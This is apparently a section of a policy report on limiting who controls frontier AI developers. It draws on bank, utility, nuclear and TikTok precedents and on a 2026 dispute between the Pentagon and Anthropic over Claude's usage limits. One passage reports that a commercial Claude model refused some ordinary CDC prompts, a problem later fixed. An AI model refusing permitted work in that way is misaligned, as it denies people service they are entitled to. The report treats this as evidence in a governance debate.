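Courts generally accept economic laws that treat groups differently if there is a rational reason for the difference, so a limit for companies with dangerous models would probably survive review. But the Constitution prohibits Congress from punishing particular people by statute. The Supreme Court relied on that prohibition in *United States v. Brown* (1965) to strike down a law that barred Communist Party members from union leadership.

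Only a handful of people control frontier developers, so a founder could argue that Congress wrote a general law to target one person. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by covering future controllers, applying the same threshold to everyone and avoiding speeches that express hostility toward a particular controller, such as Elon Musk.

A founder might also bring a free speech claim, arguing that choosing how a model answers is a form of expression. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it, but the Court relied heavily on the danger from a foreign adversary and warned that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis. An American founder would therefore have a stronger claim than TikTok's owner did.

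#### State corporate law

State law normally governs how many votes a share has, and it gives companies a lot of freedom. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and SpaceX a Texas one. A federal statute would override both states' rules, so a founder couldn't avoid it by moving a company from one state to the other.

An agency would need clear authority from Congress, though. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule that stopped stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because Congress hadn't given the SEC power over that part of corporate governance.

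States can restrict shareholders' voting rights too. An Indiana law took votes away from investors who bought large stakes in certain companies, unless the other shareholders agreed to restore them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987). But the law applied to new purchases, so it is much less useful against a founder who already has control.

### How banks handle domestic control

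The United States can regulate who controls a company regardless of the buyer's nationality, as it does in banking. Anyone who wants 25% of a bank's voting shares must notify a federal regulator 60 days in advance, and the same duty often applies at 10%. The regulator reviews the buyer's finances, competence and integrity, and can block the purchase.

Bank regulators also look beyond votes. The Federal Reserve presumes that a company with 15% of a bank's voting shares controls it if business between them accounts for at least 2% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses. An AI law would need a similar rule. Otherwise, Pellham's founder could give up votes and sign a contract that required the founder's approval for every new model.

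If a banking regulator proves serious misconduct at a hearing, it can ban someone from the industry and stop them from voting for any insured bank's directors. This is the closest American law comes to a domestic version of the FOCI rules, since it removes a citizen's shareholder votes without their consent.

But there are two large differences. Bank rules require a controller to be suitable but don't prohibit concentrated control, so a family with a good record can own an entire bank. Pellham's founder might pass a similar check and keep all 60% of the votes. Banks also need a charter and benefit from federal deposit insurance, so their owners know from the start that they are entering a heavily regulated business. Courts have relied on this when rejecting takings claims by bank shareholders, but the founders of AI companies had no such warning.

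A long transition would make an AI law fairer. When Congress extended its restrictions on bank holding companies in 1970, it gave many of them until the end of 1980 to sell businesses they could no longer own. Ten years would be far too long for anyone worried about the next few generations of models. Congress could apply the limit to new companies immediately and give existing founders two years, but the founders who cause the most concern would then keep their votes for those two years, which may be when control matters most.

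### Power that doesn't come from votes

A board's formal authority can be of little use against a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the board fired Altman on November 17 for not being consistently candid with the directors. Three days later, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was chief executive again by November 22, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a seat.

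Loyalty was probably only one reason for the revolt. Employees had a large financial stake in the company, and its investors also wanted Altman back. But Altman won without a controlling block of shares, so a limit on votes wouldn't have changed the outcome.

Nordhav has nothing like this influence at Calder. If the proxy holders ignored the Nordhav chief executive's wish to build weather radars, no engineer in Virginia would threaten to resign. At Pellham, the proxy holders could win every vote and then back down because 500 researchers had promised to follow the founder to a competitor. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so Pellham couldn't easily stop them.

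At Anthropic, staff support can also become legal power, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Congress could bar a controller from being chief executive of the company they control, or from running any company with a covered frontier model. Bank regulators can impose a similar industry-wide ban, but only after proving misconduct. Without that requirement, the government could exclude a capable executive from the whole industry because colleagues liked working for them. A voting limit would therefore constrain someone like Page, who has many votes at Alphabet but doesn't run it, much more than a chief executive whose staff would quit over their removal.

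## What if the government overseeing the insulation is itself the danger?

Any limit on Pellham AI's founder gives somebody else more say over the company. The defense model gives that say to the executive branch, on the assumption that the branch is loyal.

At Calder Radar, government officials approve the proxy holders, write the agreement, settle disputes about its meaning and can revoke the clearance the company needs to stay in business. This arrangement is fairly safe because the government owns the secrets and buys the radars, so an official who meddled would mostly damage the government's own equipment.

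Banks, schools and newspapers also use Pellham's model. Suppose Congress gave the founder's votes to three proxy holders on the standard defense terms, which put the national interest ahead of the owner's. A senior official then tells them that the national interest requires the model to help identify people in photographs of a protest, and to stop answering questions about a leaked document. The proxy holders can object, but the Department of Defense makes the final decision on what the agreement requires. If they give in, Pellham changes its general model and every customer gets the new behavior.

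The official would be stretching the agreement, which exists to protect classified information and gives the department no right to design products. But the founder, who might have fought back, would no longer have the votes to do so. And whenever the Pentagon wanted to buy from Pellham on terms the company disliked, it would be negotiating with directors it had approved.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

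In 2026 the Pentagon fought over contract terms with a company whose directors it hadn't approved. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). (The order calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, as the administration does.)

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and the $200 million award followed in July 2025. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or to see how the military used Claude.

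In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

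Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations came on March 3, under two different laws. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written its four-page risk assessment, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

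Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon award. The power to tell other businesses to avoid an AI company gives the government far more leverage over that company than being its customer does.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the laws behind the designations send challenges to different places.

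| | Section 3252, the older law | The 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

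Lin found that the government's case had narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, while conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that an open disagreement over contract terms isn't sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in any statute.

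The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their opinion. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges didn't doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions, but they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." When Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, they answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that never change.

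The majority was right that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude, but every AI developer has the same power over its own models. If that power is a security risk, a defense secretary could probably exclude any developer that refused an important contract term.

This is a problem for ownership insulation, which aims to let someone other than the owner decide how a model behaves. If independent directors had been running Anthropic and had kept the same two limits, they would have had the same power to shape Claude, so the majority's reasoning would have applied to them too. Only directors who accepted the Pentagon's terms would clearly have been safe from a designation.

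The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it doesn't let officials edit Claude or choose Anthropic's directors.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress didn't intend the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

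Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations filed a brief in support, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. They included Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The group called the security rationale a pretext, since the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. It also pointed out that the ruling governs defense contractors nationwide, because Congress sends every challenge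 under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit. (The Supreme Court could still overturn it.)

On November 20, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to reverse such rulings. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

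### Who gets new models first?

The administration may also be choosing who can use new models before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI used to pick these early users themselves. In July 2026, two unnamed people told CNBC that officials now decide which companies get early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and private companies would find and fix security flaws. One source said Gold Eagle would have the White House approve which companies get access to new models.

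A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases. The official described testing and meetings with government experts as voluntary, and said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

These accounts are hard to reconcile, because the list of early users is part of a release's scope. The sources' version fits better with other reporting. OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected some unreleased models. Still, a company may follow a request because it agrees, so this reporting doesn't prove that officials control every list.

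A voluntary request is also harder to refuse when the government can send an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools to check the behavior of AI companies that don't cooperate.

Control over early access could be a powerful way to reward friends. Suppose Pellham's next model is very good at finding security flaws, and an official picks 40 companies to use it two months before everyone else. Those companies can fix their systems before attackers get anything similar. The official could leave out a bank whose chief executive had criticized the president, and the bank might never learn why. CNBC's sources don't allege any such favoritism, but outsiders have no published criteria to check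 the choices against.

Five Democratic senators asked for such criteria in August. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that they wanted to know how officials judge a model to be a security risk, which agencies decide, what law lets them issue export-control orders and what a company can do if it disagrees. The day before the White House met AI companies to discuss its voluntary testing framework, the administration announced that the framework was finished but didn't disclose its contents.

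### Should elected officials outrank the company?

It seems undemocratic for a software supplier to forbid something Congress has allowed the military to do, because voters can replace a president but not Pellham's founder. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the military depends on it.

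Some of the evidence supports this worry. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. None of this suggests sabotage, since Anthropic fixed the CDC's problem and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to call Anthropic for an exception.

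OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that representative government, not companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

The weakness in this position is the word "lawful". The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first whether something is legal, and old laws may permit things that nobody could do when Congress passed them. Today, an official might lawfully buy location records for millions of Americans but have too few analysts to learn much about most of those people. A capable model could read every record. Voters could object at the next election, but by then the government might know a great deal about its opponents.

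People who fear insider coups worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The same worry supports letting companies refuse, because a refusal by the AI's supplier matters more when fewer people are in a position to refuse. Anthropic's two limits covered killing people and spying on a population, where human refusal has been especially important. The former officials add that the Pentagon never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully.

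But private refusal is an unreliable check. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break. The check also depends on the character of whoever runs the company. The power that lets Pellham's founder refuse to help with surveillance also lets the founder refuse to help defend a country whose government has annoyed Pellham.

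A third position is that neither side should hold the power alone. The company could decline to sell for a particular use, and the government could buy from another supplier, but neither could punish the other. Lin's ruling comes close to this, since it leaves the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

This arrangement seems best while several companies sell good models, because a refusal then does the military little harm. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would amount to a veto over policy, and Congress would need to decide which uses to allow. An insulated Pellham would also need directors who could say no to both the founder and the Pentagon, so someone other than the Pentagon should approve them.

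### Ways to divide the overseer's power

#### Reports to Congress

The older supply-chain law already requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees of a designation and explain which milder measures the department considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices without that explanation, and the designation still took effect.

A stronger law could make every designation expire after 60 days unless both houses of Congress voted to extend it. Without that vote, Anthropic's would have ended on May 2, 2026. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't give one of its houses the power to cancel an official's decision, but an expiry date avoids that problem. However, a real saboteur could escape its designation if Congress failed to vote in time.

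#### Separating the buyer from the judge

Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael assessed it instead, while also negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI assessments, but Lin found that his assessment broke the department's own rules.

Congress could move these assessments to an agency that doesn't buy AI. In Anthropic's case, such an agency would have had no contract at stake and might have asked why DCSA had cleared the company with the same limits in place. But the president had already announced the punishment, so any assessor he could fire would have been under pressure to agree with it.

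#### Shared appointments and fixed terms

That pressure is why overseers should be protected from dismissal and why more than one branch should help choose them. Senate confirmation isn't enough, since the Senate had confirmed both Hegseth and Michael. A five-member board with no more than three members from one party would be a better check, especially if it needed four votes to punish a company. The action against Anthropic would then have needed support from at least one member outside the board's largest party. Staggered six-year terms would also stop a new president from replacing the whole board at once.

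The Constitution limits Congress's power to appoint the overseers itself or protect them from dismissal. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), Congress can't appoint officials who exercise significant executive power, though it can require Senate confirmation. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down protection from dismissal for the single head of a consumer finance agency. Congress could try to avoid these limits by making the overseers directors of the company, like proxy holders, instead of federal officials. A court might still treat them as federal officials if the government chose them and gave them government powers.

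#### Court review

Courts helped Anthropic more than any other check did. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the main measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The D.C. Circuit was slower and less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering during a military conflict. The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and the court's final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed the case.

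Congress could require officials to persuade a judge before a designation takes effect, with an exception for emergencies lasting a few days. This would have spared Anthropic from being punished before the government presented its evidence. But Judges Katsas and Rao would probably have approved the designation if the case had gone to them.

The wording of the law matters more than the timing of judicial review. If Congress had adopted Henderson's reading, under which an open refusal to sell for a particular use never counts as a security risk, Anthropic would probably have won in September. The Pentagon could still have stopped buying Claude. This looks like the most useful single change, because it would stop the government from using the security-risk label as a threat in such negotiations without forcing the military to keep a supplier it doesn't want.

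#### State attorneys general

The president can't fire state attorneys general, and voters elect most of them. Congress could give the attorney general of Pellham's home state a copy of the company's insulation agreement and the right to sue if federal officials used it for anything other than its stated purpose. An official who wanted Pellham's public model to stop discussing a leaked document would then have to worry about a lawsuit.

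Giving state attorneys general this role would have changed little for Anthropic, because a state can't tell the Pentagon which models to buy. State officials can also have their own political motives, and a company facing 50 of them might get contradictory demands. Limiting the role to one or two states would help. OpenAI's blueprint would instead replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one, leaving attorneys general less to enforce.

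#### Limiting what the overseer can do

OpenAI would also limit the overseer's power directly. Its blueprint would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. Companies could still share a model with testing partners, so the evaluators couldn't choose its early users. The blueprint wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon dispute, which concerned a contract and not a release. Pellham's founder could also ignore every recommendation if the only consequence were bad publicity.

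*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes giving overseers more power. It considers a scenario in which the US government runs a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. Even with the government in charge, the report recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. It also recommends that the project plan for attempts by insiders to seize power.

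A board like this could have helped with part of the Anthropic dispute. Its experts could have tested whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, and both sides would have had to accept the answer. But the experts would have had no special authority on whether the government should be able to watch all Americans at once, which is a question for Congress.

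## Has ownership insulation worked outside classified contracts?

Several American companies that do no classified work have operated under limits on their owners' control. The best evidence that such limits can succeed comes from Oncor, a Texas power company that kept running normally while its American parent went bankrupt. TikTok's new arrangement moved most of the shares in a key company away from a foreign owner but seems to have left that owner with the algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own limits, but there is little public evidence of how well those would work in a serious conflict.

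### TikTok's algorithm

TikTok resembles an AI developer more than Calder Radar does. It serves the public, its engineers change it constantly, and its most sensitive asset is the algorithm that picks the next video for each user. ByteDance, its Chinese parent, developed the algorithm. American officials worried that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over data about Americans or change what they saw on the app.

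ByteDance first offered a plan called Project Texas. In August 2022, it gave the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States a draft agreement with many features of a FOCI mitigation agreement. A new American subsidiary, whose directors needed government approval, would hold US users' data. Oracle, an American cloud company, would host the data and inspect the app's source code. If TikTok broke certain promises, the government could shut the app down in the United States.

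TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion implementing parts of the plan, but officials rejected it for reasons described in *TikTok v. Garland*, a 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling. Some data about Americans would still have gone to ByteDance, and the government doubted that it could catch violations. Oracle would have needed an estimated three years to review the code, which was about two billion lines long, and ByteDance's engineers would presumably have rewritten much of it by then.

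In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the American business. The law prompted the present arrangement, and it applied even though TikTok had no government contract and held no government secrets.

#### Who controls the algorithm now?

In January 2026, TikTok created a joint venture to comply with the law. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and others hold 80.1% of it, China Daily (2026) reports. ByteDance holds the other 19.9% and is still the largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China (2026), a firm that analyses Chinese policy.

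The venture controls only part of what Americans think of as TikTok.

| Part of the business | Who has it |
|---|---|
| US users' data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Rules on what users may post | The joint venture |
| Retraining the algorithm on US data | The joint venture, with Oracle supervising |
| Ownership of the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture for a fee |
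| Advertising, shopping and marketing | TikTok's existing US companies |

The fourth row is the least certain. Trivium China found the announcement unclear about who owns the algorithm and relied on a December memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew.

If the memo is right, the venture controls the version of the algorithm that Americans use, and ByteDance controls the original. Retraining may remove some of ByteDance's influence, but the venture's version will still need improvements. Suppose ByteDance's engineers find a much better way to predict which videos people will finish. The venture can take the new code, which Oracle then has to check, or keep the old version and risk losing users to Instagram. Pellham Federal would face a similar choice each time its parent finished a new model.

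#### What critics say

Fortune (2026) points out that the deal looks much like the plan ByteDance proposed years ago. The main change is that ByteDance no longer owns most of the company that guards the data, though it will still earn a lot of money from the venture.

The deal may also conflict with the 2024 law. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from a country such as China hold at least 20% of it, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. But it also requires a sale to rule out any cooperation between the American business and its former owner in operating a recommendation algorithm. Licensing the algorithm looks a lot like cooperation, though a defender could answer that a company can license software without helping to run it. The law leaves the decision to the president, and the American and Chinese governments both approved the deal, according to So (2026), in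 *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*.

Other critics worry about TikTok's new controllers. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump. Within days of the handover, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The venture blamed a power failure at a data center. A power failure could cause such problems, but it is hard for outsiders to tell a technical fault from deliberate suppression.

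For AI companies, the most useful lesson may be that a government has more leverage over an owner when it can threaten more of the company's revenue. ByteDance accepted a minority stake because the law would otherwise have shut it out of the American market. A similar law would threaten most of Pellham's $2 billion in revenue, rather than just the $30 million it earns from the Pentagon. But such a law would be harder to defend in court against an American owner.

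### Oncor and its bankrupt parent

Oncor runs the largest network of power lines in Texas. In 2007, a group of investors including the private equity firms KKR and TPG bought its parent company, mostly with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The danger was that Oncor's heavily indebted owner would drain money from a company that millions of people depended on. National security was not the concern, because the investors were American and Oncor had no state secrets to protect.

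The Public Utility Commission of Texas reviewed the purchase, and the buyers accepted a "ring fence", a set of rules that separates a company's finances and decisions from its owner's.

- Most directors of Oncor, and of the holding company directly above it, had to be independent.
- Only Oncor's own board could decide to pay dividends.
- Minority investors, who came to own about 20% of Oncor, could veto dividends and sometimes its budgets.
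- Oncor kept separate accounts and couldn't use its assets to back its parent's debts.

Independent directors had to be independent of lenders as well as owners. Under conditions reprinted in a later filing with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ties to a bank that had financed the buyout seem to have disqualified a director until the bank got rid of the debt. An AI law could treat ties to a founder's lenders or a company's main cloud provider the same way.

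Suppose Oncor's parent owes its lenders $500 million next month and has no cash. It wants Oncor to cancel some new power lines and pay a dividend instead. If Oncor were an ordinary subsidiary, the parent could replace any director who refused, but the fence allows Oncor's independent directors to keep the money and build the lines.

#### The bankruptcy

Energy Future Holdings went bankrupt in 2014 with about $40 billion of debt, but its subsidiary Oncor did not. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2017) found that Oncor had provided reliable service throughout the bankruptcy and had made $6 billion to $7 billion of capital investments over five years, using its own retained earnings for the part that shareholders would normally fund. The commission credited the ring fence between the two companies with keeping Oncor out of the bankruptcy.

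This is unusually good evidence because the owner got into the kind of trouble the rules anticipated. Oncor also had steady income from customers who couldn't easily switch to another set of power lines, so it would probably have been a healthy business even without the rules. But a parent company in serious financial trouble would have a strong reason to take money from a healthy subsidiary.

#### The buyer who wanted the rules loosened

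NextEra Energy, a large American utility, then tried to buy all of Oncor in a deal that valued Oncor at about $18.7 billion. NextEra wanted to remove two of the protections, so that it could appoint and remove all but three of Oncor's directors and the minority investors would lose their veto. It said it needed this much control so that credit rating agencies would assess the two companies together, and that it would abandon the purchase if either protection stayed.

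The Public Utility Commission of Texas refused in April 2017. After the purchase, NextEra would have had about $45 billion of debt, and Oncor's revenue would have had to support about 15% of it, or

$45 billion × 15% ≈ $6.8 billion.

NextEra also had riskier businesses, such as building power plants. The only benefit to customers that it had quantified was credits of at most $3.2 million a year for four years. The commissioners accepted that NextEra ran its Florida utility well, but decided that this record couldn't replace an independent board. They refused again in June, as Utility Dive reported.

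Another American energy company, Sempra, bought the bankrupt parent's 80% stake in 2018 and kept the ring fence. It paid about $9.45 billion. NextEra had planned to spend $9.8 billion to obtain the same stake with more control, so Sempra's price was lower by

($9.8 billion − $9.45 billion) ÷ $9.8 billion ≈ 4%.

The two deals had different terms, so this is only a rough guide to what control was worth. Still, it suggests that a buyer will pay a lot for a company it can't fully direct, at least if the company earns predictable profits.

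Oncor is the best precedent for limiting an American controller, because the regulator was concerned with the owner's power and debts, not nationality. Similar restrictions could stop Pellham's founder from using the company's cash or computing power to rescue another business. They would be less useful if the founder wanted to change the model itself, because Pellham's directors would need to understand how the model was trained, whereas Oncor's directors can read the accounts and refuse a dividend. Oncor also has far less room to resist regulators than an AI developer would, since it can't move its power lines out of Texas and depends on regulators to set its prices.

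### Foreign owners of nuclear reactors

A company needs a federal licence to run a commercial nuclear reactor, whether or not it handles classified information. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from giving one to a company that a foreign interest owns, controls or dominates. The NRC's test for control is similar to the FOCI test.

#### A refusal in Maryland

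UniStar planned to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. At first, an American company and EDF, a largely state-owned French company, held roughly equal stakes in it. In November 2010, EDF bought out its partner and became the sole owner.

UniStar proposed a "negation action plan", the NRC's version of a mitigation agreement. A committee of directors who were US citizens would have had the exclusive right to make any decision that the law required to be under American control. The NRC's staff found the plan inadequate because EDF had broad authority over UniStar and every company between them.

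The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board went further in its *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012), which held that no plan could make up for 100% foreign ownership. The judges relied on the "or" in "owned, controlled, or dominated". They reasoned that "owned" would have no effect if a company could fix complete foreign ownership by giving up control. They gave UniStar 60 days to find an American partner, and it didn't find one.

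In its *Memorandum and Order* of March 2013, the full Nuclear Regulatory Commission left the refusal in place but told its staff to review the policy on foreign ownership.

This rule is much stricter than the one Nordhav would face, which would let it own all of Calder under a proxy agreement. No agreement would have let EDF own all of a reactor. A strict limit is easy to enforce, but this one made the quality of UniStar's plan irrelevant.

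#### A negotiated plan in Texas

Toshiba, the Japanese industrial group, fared better with a smaller stake. It owned just under 10% of Nuclear Innovation North America (NINA), which wanted to build two reactors at the South Texas Project. NRG Energy, an American company, owned the rest.

The South Texas Project's *Negation Action Plan* states that NINA held no classified information, but the safeguards it describes resemble Calder's. A security committee of three US citizens would have exclusive authority over nuclear safety, security and reliability. Two of them had to be independent of NINA and its owners, and the committee couldn't meet without both. The committee would settle any dispute over whether a decision belonged to it. It would also approve any new chief executive or chief nuclear officer.

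A second committee, made up of outside experts, would watch for foreign influence and could alert the government. At least half of the money for construction had to come from American sources.

The rule about money addressed a real problem, because NRG stopped investing in 2011 and Toshiba paid for the licensing work from then on. World Nuclear News' *NINA falls foul of foreign ownership law* reports that the NRC's staff considered Toshiba's shares, board seat and role as the only source of financing, and found that NINA was still ineligible. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Public Release of Partial Initial Decision)* (2014) records that the licensing judges nevertheless ruled in NINA's favor in April 2014. Kearney (2014), a nuclear news blog, notes that earlier decisions on foreign ownership had mostly concerned percentages of shares, so a case about control through funding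 was fairly new.

The Toshiba case is relevant to AI developers that depend on a few investors and suppliers. The NRC's staff treated a shareholder with less than 10% as a possible controller because it was providing the funding. An AI regulator could view cloud providers the same way, although the judges' ruling shows that funding alone may not prove control.

NINA never built the two reactors. It did not have to create the security committee until it poured the first safety-related concrete, so the plan's main safeguard was never tested.

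#### Congress relaxes the ban

Congress has since made the ban much narrower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), which took effect on July 7, exempts owners from 37 countries, including France and Japan. The countries are India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey belongs to the group but isn't exempt, because one of its government agencies was under American sanctions.

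EDF could now apply to own an entire reactor, but the NRC would still have to find that the license wouldn't endanger US defense and security or public health and safety. Congress has replaced a rigid rule with one that depends more on officials' judgment. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the exemption but warns that the NRC's finding has become the real test for these owners, and that the NRC has never published how it decides.

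The same test applies to American applicants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination (FOCD) of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* quotes the part of the Act that bars a licence for "any person within the United States" who would fail it. If AI companies needed a similar licence, a regulator could refuse Pellham on security grounds even though its founder is American. But the test is whether granting the licence would be dangerous, so a founder with a clean record might pass and keep all their votes.

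### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's limits come from charity law. It began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity.

This gave Delaware and California some leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure. The company's original plan would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned on the restructuring, says that under that plan, the separate nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. After the two states' attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the company's board.

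The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation and can require changes to a model or halt the model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

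The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some means of enforcement:

- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights.
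- The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes and send the foundation the bill.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

This is one of the better designs for a fast-moving company. Work on each model can continue without the committee's approval, but the committee can step in at any time. Suppose a new model passes OpenAI's safety tests, but Kolter's committee distrusts the tests. The committee can stop the release without asking a government official or proving that the model broke a rule. The attorneys general don't choose the directors or decide what the model says, so they would struggle to take over the product.

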